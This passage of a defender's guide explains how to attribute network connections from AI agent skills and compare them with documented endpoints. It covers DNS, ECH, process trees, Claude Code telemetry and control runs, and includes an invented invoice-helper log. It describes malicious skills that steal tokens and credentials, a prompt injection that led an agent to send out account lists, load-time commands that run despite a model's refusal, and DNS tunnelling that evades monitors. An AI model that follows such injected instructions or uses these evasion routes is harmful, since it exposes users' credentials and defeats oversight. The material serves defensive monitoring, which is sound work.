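Proxies record only the traffic that reaches them, so the firewall should block direct web connections. Decryption fails for programs that accept only certain certificates. Many Python programs use their own list of trusted roots instead of the operating system's, so a legitimate skill may stop working until an administrator adds the proxy's certificate to that list. The proxy's log also omits the name of the process that made each request. Most web requests include a User-Agent header that identifies the software, but the program can put any name in it.

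### Why a lookup and a connection are different evidence

A DNS query and an outbound connection can each occur without the other. The query shows that something asked for a name's address, and a connection record shows that a program exchanged packets with an address or tried to.

Browsers often look up domains without connecting to them. When an agent opens a page, the browser may look up the domains of the page's links in advance, so the resolver log can list sites that the agent never visited. The firewall may also block the connection that follows a lookup. The defender should mark these entries as lookups only, but keep them, because a DNS query can carry data even if no connection follows.

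Caching can instead leave a skill's lookups out of the resolver log. The operating system can reuse a DNS answer for the answer's lifetime, which is often a few minutes. If a browser looks up github.com at 9:10 and a skill's script connects there at 9:12, the log may contain only the browser's query. Sysmon's Event 22 captures more lookups because, according to EventSentry, Sysmon records them "cached or not". But a program can also store an address itself or send more requests through an open connection, and then no log will contain a new lookup.

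ClawHavoc's scripts used a bare IP address, so they would have left no DNS lookup. A sensor on the machine or a flow log would still have recorded the connection, and the missing lookup would itself have been suspicious because ordinary web software nearly always uses domain names.

The address also may not identify the site. Content delivery networks, which serve other companies' websites from their own machines, put many sites behind the same addresses. A flow-log line with an address at Cloudflare, one of the largest of these networks, could refer to the documented forecast server or to an attacker's site. The address of api.weather.example may also differ between Oslo and Madrid, and may change by next week. Documentation usually gives names, so the defender should look for the name the program used instead of working back from the address. Even the match between events 22 and 3 is ambiguous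 if a process looks up two names and receives the same address for both.

### Encrypted DNS

Traditional DNS queries are unencrypted, so anyone who controls part of the network can record them. DNS over TLS, specified in 2016, encrypts them and uses its own port. DNS over HTTPS (DoH), from 2018, sends them inside ordinary encrypted web traffic on port 443, where a firewall has trouble telling them from page loads. According to *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025), DoH deprives defenders of the domains, record types and timing patterns that intrusion detection has traditionally relied on.

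An organisation that controls the resolver can still log encrypted queries, because the resolver has to decrypt a query to answer it. The names won't appear in its log when a program sends encrypted queries to an outside resolver. Firefox does this by default in some regions, in partnership with Cloudflare, while Chrome has used DoH since May 2020 if the user's existing DNS server supports it. Neither browser's settings affect a skill's script, which normally uses the operating system's resolver unless its author has built DoH into the code.

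About 13 per cent of DNS queries are encrypted, divided almost evenly between the two methods, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). The figure appears to describe Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, whose users may be quite unlike a company's office machines. It is probably also too low, because Cloudflare's published statistics leave out the DoH queries it answers for Mozilla and other large platforms (Cloudflare, *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*).

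Nosyk, Fernandez and colleagues found in *ADoX Deployment in the Wild* that resolvers seldom encrypt their queries to authoritative servers, which hold each domain's records. An observer on that part of the route can read the domain names, but this is little help to a defender because the queries come from the resolver's address and do not show which laptop made the original request.

### Encrypted Client Hello

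Encrypted DNS still leaves the server's name readable in the ClientHello, but Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides it there too. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), in March 2026. A website that uses ECH publishes an encryption key in DNS. The client uses the key to encrypt a ClientHello containing the real name, then places it inside an outer ClientHello with a name that belongs to the hosting provider. For a site on Cloudflare, someone watching the network sees only cloudflare-ech.com, a name that can stand for more than a million domains. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues point out in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* that ECH protects the name only if DNS is encrypted too, since an ordinary DNS query would already have revealed it.

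Hajda and colleagues found ECH on 1.1 million of 13.4 million domains in February 2025, or 8.2 per cent. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 per cent of those. Actual use is much rarer. Mansfeld and Inden (2026), in *A Browser's Perspective*, report from Mozilla's own measurements that Firefox negotiates real ECH in about 0.3 per cent of TLS handshakes, and 1.4 per cent over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The lower figure seems to have hardly moved in a year. In mid-2025, Firefox made about 180 million such handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it sent only a dummy ECH field. (Browsers send the dummies so that a network cannot block ECH by blocking the field.)

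Skills' scripts probably use ECH even less. Python's standard encryption module relies on OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, reports that OpenSSL gained ECH only in version 4.0, in April 2026, and that the release will take some years to reach operating systems. Hajda and colleagues found 5,207 cases where a main domain used ECH but a subdomain did not. The third most common label among those subdomains was "api", which suggests the kind of server that scripts tend to call. These findings offer little reassurance about a particular malicious skill, because its author can choose software that supports ECH.

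The outer name may not belong to the company it suggests. Hajda and colleagues found google.com as the outer name in eight configurations on Amazon's infrastructure in Tokyo and three at the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A firewall that logs the outer name would record google.com for connections to those servers. Checking who owns the destination address would reveal the mismatch.

A sensor on the machine records a DNS lookup before it is encrypted, as long as the program uses the operating system's DNS functions. If the program does its own DNS over HTTPS (DoH), the sensor will not log event 22, but it will still log the connection to the outside resolver as event 3. An organisation can keep a list of public resolvers and investigate any program that contacts one without a known reason.

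A program that connects through a managed proxy has to give the proxy the destination's name, such as api.weather.example, whatever it later encrypts. For other traffic, Ristić describes two measures that organisations can combine. Their own resolver removes the ECH keys from its answers, so that clients fall back to a readable ClientHello, and a proxy with a custom root certificate decrypts the rest. This requires control of both the network and the machine, which a company often has over its own laptops but seldom over a contractor's.

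### Data inside a DNS query

A machine can send data to an outsider without connecting to the outsider's server. A domain's owner can run its authoritative server, and resolvers forward queries to that server for any name under the domain that they haven't cached. If a program encodes data in the left-hand part of the name, the data arrives with the query. The machine contacts only its usual resolver, so event 3 and the flow log show nothing unusual, and a firewall that blocks the outsider's server does not stop the transfer.

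Analysts call this DNS tunnelling and look for it in the size and pattern of the queries. A single name can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between two dots, so a large transfer needs many queries, and each one must be different or a cache will answer it. Typical signals are:

- names much longer than usual, or close to the limits
- hundreds of different names under one parent domain in a short time, especially from a single machine
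- labels that look like random characters instead of words
- heavy use of record types that can hold free text, which give the outsider room to reply
- many lookups under a domain to which the machine never connects

None of these is conclusive. Content delivery networks, advertising systems and some antivirus products also generate long, random-looking names. The signals are weakest when little data is stolen. For example, an API key may fit into one or two queries, too few to stand out by volume. Comparing the queries with the documentation doesn't depend on volume, because even a single query under an undocumented domain is a discrepancy if the defender has the name and can link it to the skill.

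Resolver logs and event 22 both contain the full name, and Elastic notes that some detection rules use event 22 to find tunnelling. DoH to an outside resolver would hide the names from a network observer, which is another reason to make programs use the organisation's resolver.

### Agents that run in a vendor's cloud

All these methods require the agent's traffic to leave from a machine or network that the defender controls. A skill on claude.ai runs on Anthropic's servers. If it contacts webhook.site, the DNS query goes to a resolver Anthropic chose and the connection leaves from Anthropic's network. The customer's logs contain only the user's connection to claude.ai, which looks the same whatever the skill does.

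When an agent runs on a vendor's service, the customer depends on what the vendor records and shares. A record of the agent's actions may show that it ran a script but not which servers the script contacted. Before allowing third-party skills on such a service, an organisation should ask whether it can export DNS and connection logs, and how long the vendor keeps them. If it can't export them, it can't check the skill's traffic there, and the practical choice is to turn off network access or limit it to an allowlist, if the service has those settings. A trial run on the customer's own machine can provide some evidence, but the skill may behave differently on the vendor's service.

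The same gap can occur when the agent runs on the user's laptop, because some model providers run their web search and page fetching tools on their own servers. When the agent uses one of these tools, the laptop connects only to the provider, which is part of the platform baseline (B), so local logs don't show the site the tool visited.

An organisation that runs agents on virtual machines in its own cloud account can install sensors on those machines. The large cloud companies also offer flow logs and DNS query logs, but the organisation usually has to turn them on before the first skill runs.

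### The privacy cost of decrypting staff traffic

A decrypting proxy gives the fullest record of a skill's requests, but it records everything else that passes through it in the same detail. That can include passwords, medical appointments, bank statements and messages to a union representative. The proxy is also an attractive target, because someone who breaks into it can read traffic from every machine that trusts its certificate. Logs without decryption are less intrusive, but even the name of a clinic's website can reveal a good deal.

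Monitoring laws vary by country and often require employers to notify staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had monitored his messages. Among other failings, the courts had not established whether the employer had told him about the monitoring in advance.

Many organisations limit the intrusion by leaving banking and health sites encrypted, and a proxy commonly uses the name in the ClientHello to decide which connections to exempt. ECH interferes with this by hiding the name. Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025) argues that regulated firms, unable to decrypt selectively, may have little choice but to decrypt everything. Corrata has a commercial interest in the subject, and the pressure to decrypt everything is still slight because only 0.3 per cent of Firefox's handshakes use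 ECH, but the argument is sound for networks that rely on the visible name to choose exemptions.

An organisation has little reason to decrypt everyone's browsing for this check. It can run the agent in a separate container or virtual machine and send only that traffic through the decrypting proxy. It can exempt the connection to the model provider, which contains whatever staff have typed into the agent and is already in the baseline. The proxy can log addresses and byte counts without storing content, and delete the logs once the period for investigating a discrepancy has passed. Logging paths requires some care, because web addresses sometimes include names, search terms or login tokens. If even this is too intrusive, the machine's sensor and a proxy without decryption can together identify the program and the server's name, which is enough to check documentation that lists domains.

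## Linking a connection to the skill that caused it

A sensor on the machine can record that python3 connected to api.weather.example, but its log has no field for the skill. The operating system tracks programs and users, not skills. When the agent follows the weather skill's instructions to fetch a forecast, it starts a shell, and the shell starts Python. If the user had made the same request without the skill, the agent might have started the same programs in the same order.

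A connection is even harder to link to a skill that consists only of instructions. The agent may follow them with its own page-fetching tool, and the connection then comes from the agent's process, as do its calls to its model provider and its requests for pages that the user wanted.

Attribution means deciding which skill, if any, caused a recorded connection. A skill caused a connection if the connection would not have happened without it. Only a run without the skill tests this directly. Process trees and logs show how a connection came about. They are weaker evidence but take much less work to collect, so a defender normally starts with them.

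### Process trees

Every process has a parent, the process that started it. A monitor that records each process as it starts can build a tree with the agent at the root and every program that the agent started, directly or indirectly, beneath it. The monitor can then separate the agent's connections from those of the user's browser and mail program.

Within the tree, the best evidence is a script's path. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a placeholder that skill authors can put in SKILL.md, which Claude Code replaces with the path to the skill's folder. The command line then contains a full path, such as `~/.claude/skills/invoice-helper/scripts/reconcile.py`. If that process, or a program it started, opens a connection, invoice-helper almost certainly caused it. The main exception is when the agent ran the script because the user or another skill told it to.

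The path doesn't identify the skill when a skill's instructions have the agent run a general program such as curl, because the command line contains the address but not the skill's folder. The defender can search the text of the installed skills for that address, and a match in only one of them is good evidence that this skill caused the connection. The search will fail if the model composed the address itself.

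A process tree can also lose the link between a connection and the agent. On Linux, if a parent exits while its child is still running, the system assigns the child a new parent. A monitor that looks up the parent only when the connection occurs will no longer find the agent. To avoid this, the monitor has to record each process's parent when the process starts. A script can also hand work to a program that was already running, such as a browser or the system's job scheduler, in which case the connection comes from a process the agent didn't start.

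### Tracing from the model's output to the connection

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a Linux monitor that adds evidence about why the agent acted. It uses eBPF, the kernel feature that many Linux sensors rely on, to follow the agent and its descendants. It also attaches to the encryption library, where it can copy the model's responses in readable form. It then links responses to actions in three ways:

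- The process tree shows which programs descend from the agent.
- A time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds connects a model response with the actions that immediately follow it.
- Text matching finds file names, web addresses or commands that occur both in the response and in the programs' system calls.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a software project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The AgentSight monitor reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model used these to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9 per cent across three kinds of programming work, each run three times.

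Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together establish causal relationships "definitively", which is too strong. A time window and a text match are rules of thumb, and the paper reports neither how often they link the wrong events nor any test with skills. The signals also link a connection only to a model response, while the check needs to link it to the skill that prompted the response. If a script contains a server's address, the model may never have produced that address, in which case text matching will find nothing and the process tree has to supply the link.

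### What Claude Code and Cowork log about skills

The agent's own logs can fill part of this gap because they can record which skill it loaded. Claude Code can export logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the records, four of which matter most for attribution.

| Record | What it provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill activation | When a skill started, where it was loaded from, and whether the user, the model or another skill invoked it | No matching record of when the skill stops |
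| Tool result | When a tool finished, how long it ran and, if enabled, the full command | No listed field for the skill |
| API request | The skill active when the agent called the model | No command or outside destination |
| Trace | The chain from a user's prompt to the model and tool calls that followed | A beta feature, off by default |

An organisation has to switch on both the export and tool details. Without tool details, the activation record gives every third-party skill the same placeholder name, `custom_skill`. The API request record, by contrast, gives the names of skills that users added themselves but replaces the name of any skill from a third-party plugin (a package that can contain several skills) with "third-party".

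The defender first finds the tool call that was running when the connection was made. If a command ran for six seconds and finished at 14:02:34, it started at about 14:02:28, so a connection at 14:02:31 falls within that period. The match is strong if the process tree also shows that the command's shell started the program that made the connection. The defender can then use the prompt identifier in each record to find the skills activated in response to that prompt.

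The last step, from the prompt to the skill, is the weakest, because a skill can cause a connection hours after it was activated, in response to an unrelated prompt. Once someone invokes a skill, its text stays in the conversation, and Anthropic advises authors to write guidance that should apply throughout a task as standing instructions. When a conversation fills the model's available space, Claude Code summarises it and then reattaches up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill. A skill may also register hooks, commands that run automatically on certain events, which stay active for the rest of the session.

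Searching only the minute after activation would miss later connections, so it is better to treat every skill activated earlier in the session as a candidate. This would leave several candidates, and an investigator can use the process tree and the skills' text to choose between them. The candidates should include skills that nobody deliberately installed, because a software project can contain its own skills folder, and Claude Code loads skills from a subfolder when the agent first opens a file there. An inventory such as the one Cato Networks sells can help compile the list. It counts how often each skill was invoked and by how many users, although it identifies users only on a best-effort basis.

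Skills that run in a subagent, a separate helper with its own conversation, are easier to follow because the trace marks the subagent's model and tool calls with its identifier. A skill's author can request a subagent in the frontmatter. By default such a skill runs in the background, so its connections may overlap in time with the main agent's, but the identifier still distinguishes the two agents' tool calls.

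Tracing can also avoid the need to match times. When it is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, that identifies the tool call. The command's child programs normally inherit it. According to Anthropic, if a script produces its own trace records, they appear beneath the tool call that started it. Few skill scripts are likely to produce them, but a sensor that records environment variables could also link a program to its tool call. A missing variable proves little, because any program can remove it.

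Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps similar records. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, these include the skills used in a session, but skills from other publishers again appear under placeholder names unless the organisation captures tool details.

### One container per skill

A defender can avoid much of this matching by running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and installing only one third-party skill there. If each container also has its own network address, the defender can use a firewall log to tell which skill was installed in the container a connection came from, even if the log doesn't name programs. A background program stays in the container after its parent process exits, and a scheduled job also runs there if the container is still running when the job is due.

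This leaves only one candidate skill, but the agent still calls its model provider and opens pages for the user, so the defender has to separate those connections from the skill's. Claude Code also comes with its own skills, which a setting can turn off.

Many tasks need more than one skill, and some skills call others. In the sandbox runs by Pandey and colleagues, the agent invoked another skill when running 1,479 of the 6,309 listings. If a defender removes the other skill from the container, the first may fail or work differently, but if both stay, the defender can't tell from the container alone which one made a connection. Separate containers are therefore more practical for reviewing a new skill or settling a doubtful case than for everyday work.

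### Control runs

A control run repeats a task without the skill. The defender starts two identical containers, installs the skill in only one, gives both agents the same request and compares the destinations they contact. If telemetry-sync.example appears only in the run with the skill, the skill probably caused the connection. If it appears in both, the agent or the task is a more likely cause.

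Both containers should be fresh. If the first run has already downloaded a software library, the second may not contact the package registry, and the skill would not have caused that difference.

One pair of runs is seldom enough, because an agent may solve the same task in different ways. Suppose that the agent would contact a certain site in one run out of five without any skill. If the runs are independent, the chance that the site is absent from all n control runs is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for five runs and 11 per cent for ten. It takes fourteen runs to bring the chance below 5 per cent. The defender would need many more for a site that the agent rarely contacts without the skill.

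Removing the skill can also add destinations to the control run, because the agent still has to process the invoices and may search the web for a method that invoice-helper would have supplied. If one of these destinations is a large shared service such as GitHub, subtracting it by domain name could also remove a connection that the skill made to a different project there. The comparison should therefore include the program that made each connection and, where the log contains it, the URL path.

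Pandey and colleagues ran controls for a small part of their sample. Shell use and access to environment variables appeared in the control run for every listing in that group, so neither could be attributed to the skill rather than the agent. The paper does not state the size of the group. Elsewhere it reports shell use in 518 listings and environment reads also in 518. These may be the listings with controls, though the paper doesn't make that connection.

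Broad categories of behaviour can be weak evidence that a skill caused something. The agent used the shell in every one of those control runs, with no skill involved, so an alert for shell use would not show that a skill was responsible. Controls may still be useful for network destinations, which are much more specific, because few coding agents would contact telemetry-sync.example without being told to. The paper reports no comparison with control runs for individual servers.

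Pandey and colleagues ran most of the listings once, without a control, so they describe what they observed as "co-occurrent" with a listing and do not attribute it to the skill. To remove the agent's own activity, they dropped any process or tool name that appeared in at least half of all listings, along with four programs they knew belonged to the agent. This filter avoids thousands of control runs, but it can miss agent habits that appear in fewer than half of the listings. It also drops common programs from the results for skills that specifically asked for them.

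A defender could use prevalence the same way for destinations, adding a host to the platform baseline (B) if the agent contacts it regardless of which skill is loaded. Building the baseline from control runs is safer, because many skills may contact a host that the agent itself doesn't need.

### Commands that run while a skill loads

Usually the model reads a skill, decides on a command and calls a tool. But Claude Code runs load-time commands, such as the `gh pr diff` line in Anthropic's example skill, before the model receives the skill's text.

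Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows the security risk of commands that run when a skill loads. The researchers had found a skill called Clawsights, which offered to rank people by their use of Claude Code and told the agent to upload the user's GitHub access token. They changed the destination to their own domain and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused. They then moved the theft into load-time commands. The model again replied that it would not execute the skill, but Claude Code had already run the commands.

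The model's refusal is therefore no evidence that a skill made no connections. The conversation and the network log will seem to contradict each other, and the network log is right. (A refusal isn't guaranteed in any case. In later tests, Datadog Security Labs found that Opus 4.7 consistently carried out the version with ordinary instructions and did not notice the theft.)

Load-time commands are also hard to trace with a monitor that starts from the model's decisions. AgentSight uses a time window and text matching to link a command to the model response that led to it, but no model response leads to a load-time command. Anthropic lists no log event specifically for these commands, so a search for the matching tool call may find nothing.

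A load-time command still appears in the process tree as a descendant of Claude Code. The skill activation record should be close to it in time, and the defender can compare the recorded command line with the command in SKILL.md. When all three match, the command is one of the easier cases to attribute, because there is no model decision to reconstruct.

Administrators can prevent the problem with a managed setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, which covers users' personal skills and those from projects, plugins and added folders. Claude Code already replaces such commands with a placeholder in desktop Cowork sessions. It still runs them in cloud sessions, where Anthropic relies on the session's container to isolate them.

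### Commands that a user pastes into a terminal

A skill's documentation may include instructions for the user to copy a command into a terminal, as the ClawHavoc skills did. The resulting connection comes from outside the agent's process tree, so AgentSight would not record it. Running the agent in a container would not help either if the user pastes the command outside the container.

To find these connections, the defender needs a sensor that covers the whole machine and has to compare command lines with the text of the installed skills. An exact match with a long or unusual command is strong evidence that the command came from the skill, especially soon after installation. A match with a short command that also appears in hundreds of tutorials is much weaker evidence. Even a good match covers only the documented command, so if that command downloads a second program, the defender has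 to follow the process tree from the terminal to find that program's connections.

A user who pasted a command an hour ago can usually say where it came from, so asking them may settle the question faster than searching the logs.

### Pages that the user's task requires

Suppose a user asks the agent to compare an invoice with the tax rates on a government website. The agent opens the site while invoice-helper is active, and its API request record lists invoice-helper. A monitor that links every connection during that period to the active skill would wrongly attribute this one to invoice-helper, even though the user requested the page.

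A connection is easy to attribute if its address appears in the user's prompt. Claude Code leaves prompts out of its logs by default, so an organisation has to decide whether logging them is worth the loss of privacy. A compromise is to keep prompts out of the central log and ask the user about the few connections that remain unexplained.

Often the user names only a topic, and the agent chooses pages from search results. The defender can then check whether the address appeared in the results the agent received before it opened the page. If it did, the likely cause is the user's request, but if the address came from SKILL.md, the likely cause is the skill. A page can also cause connections by loading material from other servers or by containing instructions that send the agent elsewhere, as in the AgentSight test. The defender should record these connections as caused by the page, because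 removing the skill would not prevent them.

### Eight connections during the use of invoice-helper

The following log is invented. A skill called invoice-helper documents a single endpoint, api.ledger.example. At 14:02 a user asks Claude Code to check the March invoices against the company's ledger and apply the tax rates at rates.example. The defender has a sensor on the whole machine, a DNS log, and Claude Code's records, with logging of prompts and tool details switched on.

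High confidence means the records link the connection to a cause and leave no likely alternative. Medium means the link is good but an alternative remains, and low means the records are not enough to identify the cause.

| Row | Time | Program and destination | Attribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:09 | The agent, to the model provider's API | The agent itself | High |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | The skill's script, to api.ledger.example | invoice-helper | High |
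| 3 | 14:02:31 | The skill's script, to ledger.cdn.example | invoice-helper | High |
| 4 | 14:03:05 | A package installer, to a package registry | invoice-helper, indirectly | Medium |
| 5 | 14:03:20 | The skill's script, to telemetry-sync.example | invoice-helper | High |
| 6 | 14:04:12 | The agent, to rates.example | The user's request | High |
| 7 | 14:21:40 | curl, to files.example | invoice-helper or a second skill | Low |
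| 8 | 03:00:00, next day | A scheduled job, to 198.51.100.24 | Unknown | Low |

Row 1 is the agent's routine call to its model provider. In rows 2, 3 and 5, the command line contains the path of a script in invoice-helper's folder.

Interpreting row 3 also requires the DNS log, which shows that api.ledger.example is an alias for ledger.cdn.example, a host at a content delivery network. The sensor labelled the connection in row 3 with ledger.cdn.example, so rows 2 and 3 may describe the same connection. Without the DNS log, the defender could still attribute row 3 to the skill but would not know that the connection led to the documented service.

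The confidence in row 5 applies to the skill as a whole. The address may be in the author's script or in a library that the script loads. That difference matters when judging the author's intentions, but in both cases running invoice-helper caused the connection.

Row 4 is less certain because the agent started the installer, not the skill's script. The tool log shows that the script stopped with an error about a missing library and that the agent then installed it, which suggests that invoice-helper caused the connection. The agent might have installed the same library for the invoices even without the skill. A few control runs without the skill, in fresh containers, would show whether it does.

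In row 6, the user's prompt contains the address, so the fact that invoice-helper was active at the time is not evidence that it caused the connection. If the organisation had not logged prompts, the confidence would fall to medium until someone asked the user.

By row 7 the agent had activated a second skill, for filling in PDF forms. The process tree shows that curl came from the agent's shell, and the tool log contains the full command, but neither skill's text mentions files.example. The defender can be confident that the connection came from this agent session but can't tell from these records which skill caused it. Choosing the most recently activated one would be a guess. Running each skill alone in a container, with the same documents, might show which skill was responsible.

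Row 8 has no agent in its process tree, and no agent session was open at 03:00. The system's scheduler started the job, which could belong to a backup program, something the user installed months ago, or invoice-helper. The defender has to find out what created the job. If the sensor's process log shows that invoice-helper's script ran the scheduling command at 14:03, the defender can attribute the connection to invoice-helper with high confidence, even though the script ran about thirteen hours earlier. If those records no longer exist, the row stays unattributed.

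The observed set (O) for invoice-helper therefore contains rows 2 to 5. Row 1 belongs to the platform baseline and row 6 to the user's task. Rows 7 and 8 go on a list of unattributed connections, which someone still has to examine. Dropping them because they can't be clearly linked to a skill would favour the skills that leave the fewest traces.

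## Comparing observed destinations with documented ones

The comparison is a subtraction of sets. The defender starts with the observed set (O), the endpoints linked to the skill, and removes every endpoint that is also in the documented set (D) or the platform baseline (B). Whatever remains is a discrepancy:

discrepancies = O \ (D ∪ B)

Here D ∪ B means everything in either set. The subtraction finds only endpoints in O that are missing from D ∪ B. An endpoint in D that never appears in O is not a discrepancy, because the user may not have asked for the task that needs it. It is still worth recording, since the skill could start contacting it later without causing a discrepancy.

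Most of the work is deciding whether a logged endpoint and a documented one are the same. For example, a log may contain `API.Ledger.example.` with a port number where SKILL.md has "the Ledger API".

### A procedure for the comparison

The defender, or a program, takes these steps for each connection in O.

1. Find the name. Use the domain name that the program looked up, taken from the DNS record for the same process. If the program connected to an IP address without a lookup, keep the address.
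2. Normalise it. Put the name in lower case, remove any final dot and convert names in other alphabets to their standard ASCII form. If the documentation gives a web address without a port, fill in 443 for https and 80 for http.
3. Compare it with B. If the endpoint is in B and the agent's own process made the connection, it is baseline traffic. If a skill's script contacted the same endpoint, go on to the next step, because B describes only what the agent does by itself.
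4. Compare it with D. If the name and port match an entry, the connection is documented. On a site that many customers share, such as github.com, the path has to match too.
5. Look for a redirect. If a documented server sent the program on to this endpoint, label the connection "redirected" and keep it for review.
6. Record anything left as a discrepancy, along with the program, the time and the amount of data.

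### Strict and loose matching

Suppose D contains only api.ledger.example. Four possible rules for step 4, from strictest to loosest, give different results for the same log.

| Observed name | Exact name only | Also its subdomains | Anything under ledger.example | Anything at the same hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.ledger.example | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| eu.api.ledger.example | Discrepancy | Match | Match | Match |
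| billing.ledger.example | Discrepancy | Discrepancy | Match | Match |
| other-customer.cdn.example | Discrepancy | Discrepancy | Discrepancy | Match |

The strictest rule raises three alarms, two of them for servers that probably belong to the ledger company. The loosest rule raises none, even for a server run by an unrelated party that uses the same content delivery network. Accepting the documented name and its subdomains is a sensible default.

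Accepting a whole domain is safe only if one organisation controls all of it. GitHub gives each user a separate site under github.io, so if a skill documented one user's site, a rule that accepted everything under github.io would accept every other user's site too. The Public Suffix List, a community list that Mozilla started, includes many such shared domains. The program should also compare names part by part from the right. A plain text search for ledger.example would find it inside ledger.example.collector.example, which belongs to whoever owns collector.example.

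Aliases and redirects look alike in a log but need different treatment. With a DNS alias, the program looks up api.ledger.example and the DNS answer leads to a machine with another name. The defender should compare the name the program looked up with the documentation, because the program never requested the other one. With a redirect, the documented server tells the program to request a different address, and the program makes a new lookup and a new connection. Download services often do this, but redirected connections stay on the list at a low rank. If the defender cleared them all automatically, the owner of a documented server could send the skill anywhere. The redirect itself is likely to be recorded only by a decrypting proxy or in the program's own log. Without either, the new destination looks like any other discrepancy.

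Ports should match fairly strictly. If a skill documents a web service, connections to ports 80 and 443 are both normal, but a connection to the same server's remote-login port is a discrepancy. A bare IP address should count as a match only if the documentation gives that address.

### Verdicts on invoice-helper's connections

invoice-helper, the invented skill whose eight connections the previous section attributed, documents only api.ledger.example.

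| Row | Destination | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model provider's API | In B, and the agent's own process made the connection | Baseline |
| 2 | api.ledger.example | In D | Documented |
| 3 | ledger.cdn.example | Alias of a name in D | Documented |
| 4 | Package registry | In neither D nor B | Discrepancy, probably harmless |
| 5 | telemetry-sync.example | In neither D nor B | Discrepancy |
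| 6 | rates.example | Outside O, because the user asked for the page | No verdict on the skill |
| 7 | files.example | Not yet in O, and in neither skill's documentation | Unresolved, but a discrepancy if either skill caused it |
| 8 | 198.51.100.24 | Not yet in O, and D contains no IP addresses | Unresolved, but a discrepancy if invoice-helper caused it |

Row 4 could move to the baseline if control runs showed that the agent contacts the registry without any skill. The defender should still record which library the agent installed, because a registry can host both malicious and legitimate libraries.

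Row 7's low-confidence attribution doesn't affect the comparison, because neither candidate skill documents files.example. The remaining innocent explanation is that the agent chose the site itself while working on the user's request.

### Which discrepancy to examine first

Rows 4 and 5 have the same verdict in the comparison, though few investigators would start with the package registry. Investigators can use five further signals to decide which discrepancies to examine first.

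| Signal | What raises concern | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The process opened a file of keys or passwords shortly before connecting | An honest skill has to read the key for its own service |
| Domain age | Someone registered the domain days or weeks ago | New companies have new domains, and thieves can use old public services |
| Reputation | The domain is on a threat list, or no other machine in the organisation contacts it | A new malicious domain may be on no list |
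| Data volume | The program sent much more than the task needs | A stolen key is only a few dozen characters |
| Timing | Connections repeat at fixed intervals or occur when nobody is using the skill | Update checks and backups do the same |

The comparison should start with credential access. Liu and colleagues studied 157 confirmed malicious skills and found that 58 both harvested credentials and sent data out. The odds that a malicious skill sent data out were 2.24 times as high if it also harvested credentials. The researchers point out that either behaviour can be innocent alone, as in ordinary logging. But their calculation covers only malicious skills, so it doesn't measure how well the combination distinguishes them from honest ones.

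The sample also includes skills much like invoice-helper. A workflow skill called Flow Nexus read credentials from environment variables and sent them to an endpoint disguised as an "analytics" service, so a name like telemetry-sync.example is not evidence that a destination is safe. A presentation skill called pptx opened a remote-control connection every 30 seconds, and connections that regular are easy to notice in a log.

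Suppose the sensor shows that invoice-helper's script opened the user's cloud credentials file two seconds before the connection in row 5, the domain telemetry-sync.example was eleven days old, and the script sent 2 kilobytes. Row 5 ranks first, even though 2 kilobytes is very little data. Row 8 ranks second because the connection went to a bare address at 3 a.m., and row 7 ranks third. Row 4 ranks last because many machines contact the registry and most of the data flows inwards. A defender could combine these signals into a score, but the weights would be guesses until tested on skills known to be good or bad.

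Documented connections are also worth checking for credentials and data volume. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that mails a report to the recipient the user named, then mails the workspace's credential file to the same address. The paper's system therefore checks each message's recipient and contents, and how much the skill has sent so far.

### When the documentation describes a purpose but names no host

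Suppose invoice-helper's SKILL.md included the line "sends anonymous usage statistics to the developer". The domain telemetry-sync.example would still not appear in the file, but a reader could reasonably expect such a connection. Before clearing row 5, the defender would need evidence that the domain belongs to the developer and that the script sent only usage statistics.

A skill's stated purpose can also give reason to question a connection. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a skill called deep-work, whose stated purpose is to track work sessions locally and chart them. Its instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, which local tracking doesn't require.

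Mobile app researchers dealt with the same problem years earlier. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) checked the personal data sent by 13,796 Android apps against the apps' privacy policies. Their tool, PoliCheck, used decrypted traffic from apps running on a modified Android. It treated each transfer as a pair of recipient and data type, such as Unity and the phone's advertising identifier. Privacy policies name companies instead of domains, so the researchers mapped 2,243 domains to 112 recipients. They also built a hierarchy of terms so that the tool could match a broad statement to a specific transfer. In this hierarchy, AdMob (Google's advertising service) is an advertiser, and an advertiser is a third party.

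PoliCheck sorted 45,603 transfers into five classes. (The paper contains two slightly different sets of counts, and these are the ones that add up to its total.)

| Class | What the policy contains | Transfers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact recipient and type of data | 223 | 0.5% |
| Vague | A broader term for one or both | 25,578 | 56.1% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the transfer | 14,409 | 31.6% |
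| Incorrect | A denial that the transfer happens | 1,930 | 4.2% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that contradict each other | 3,463 | 7.6% |

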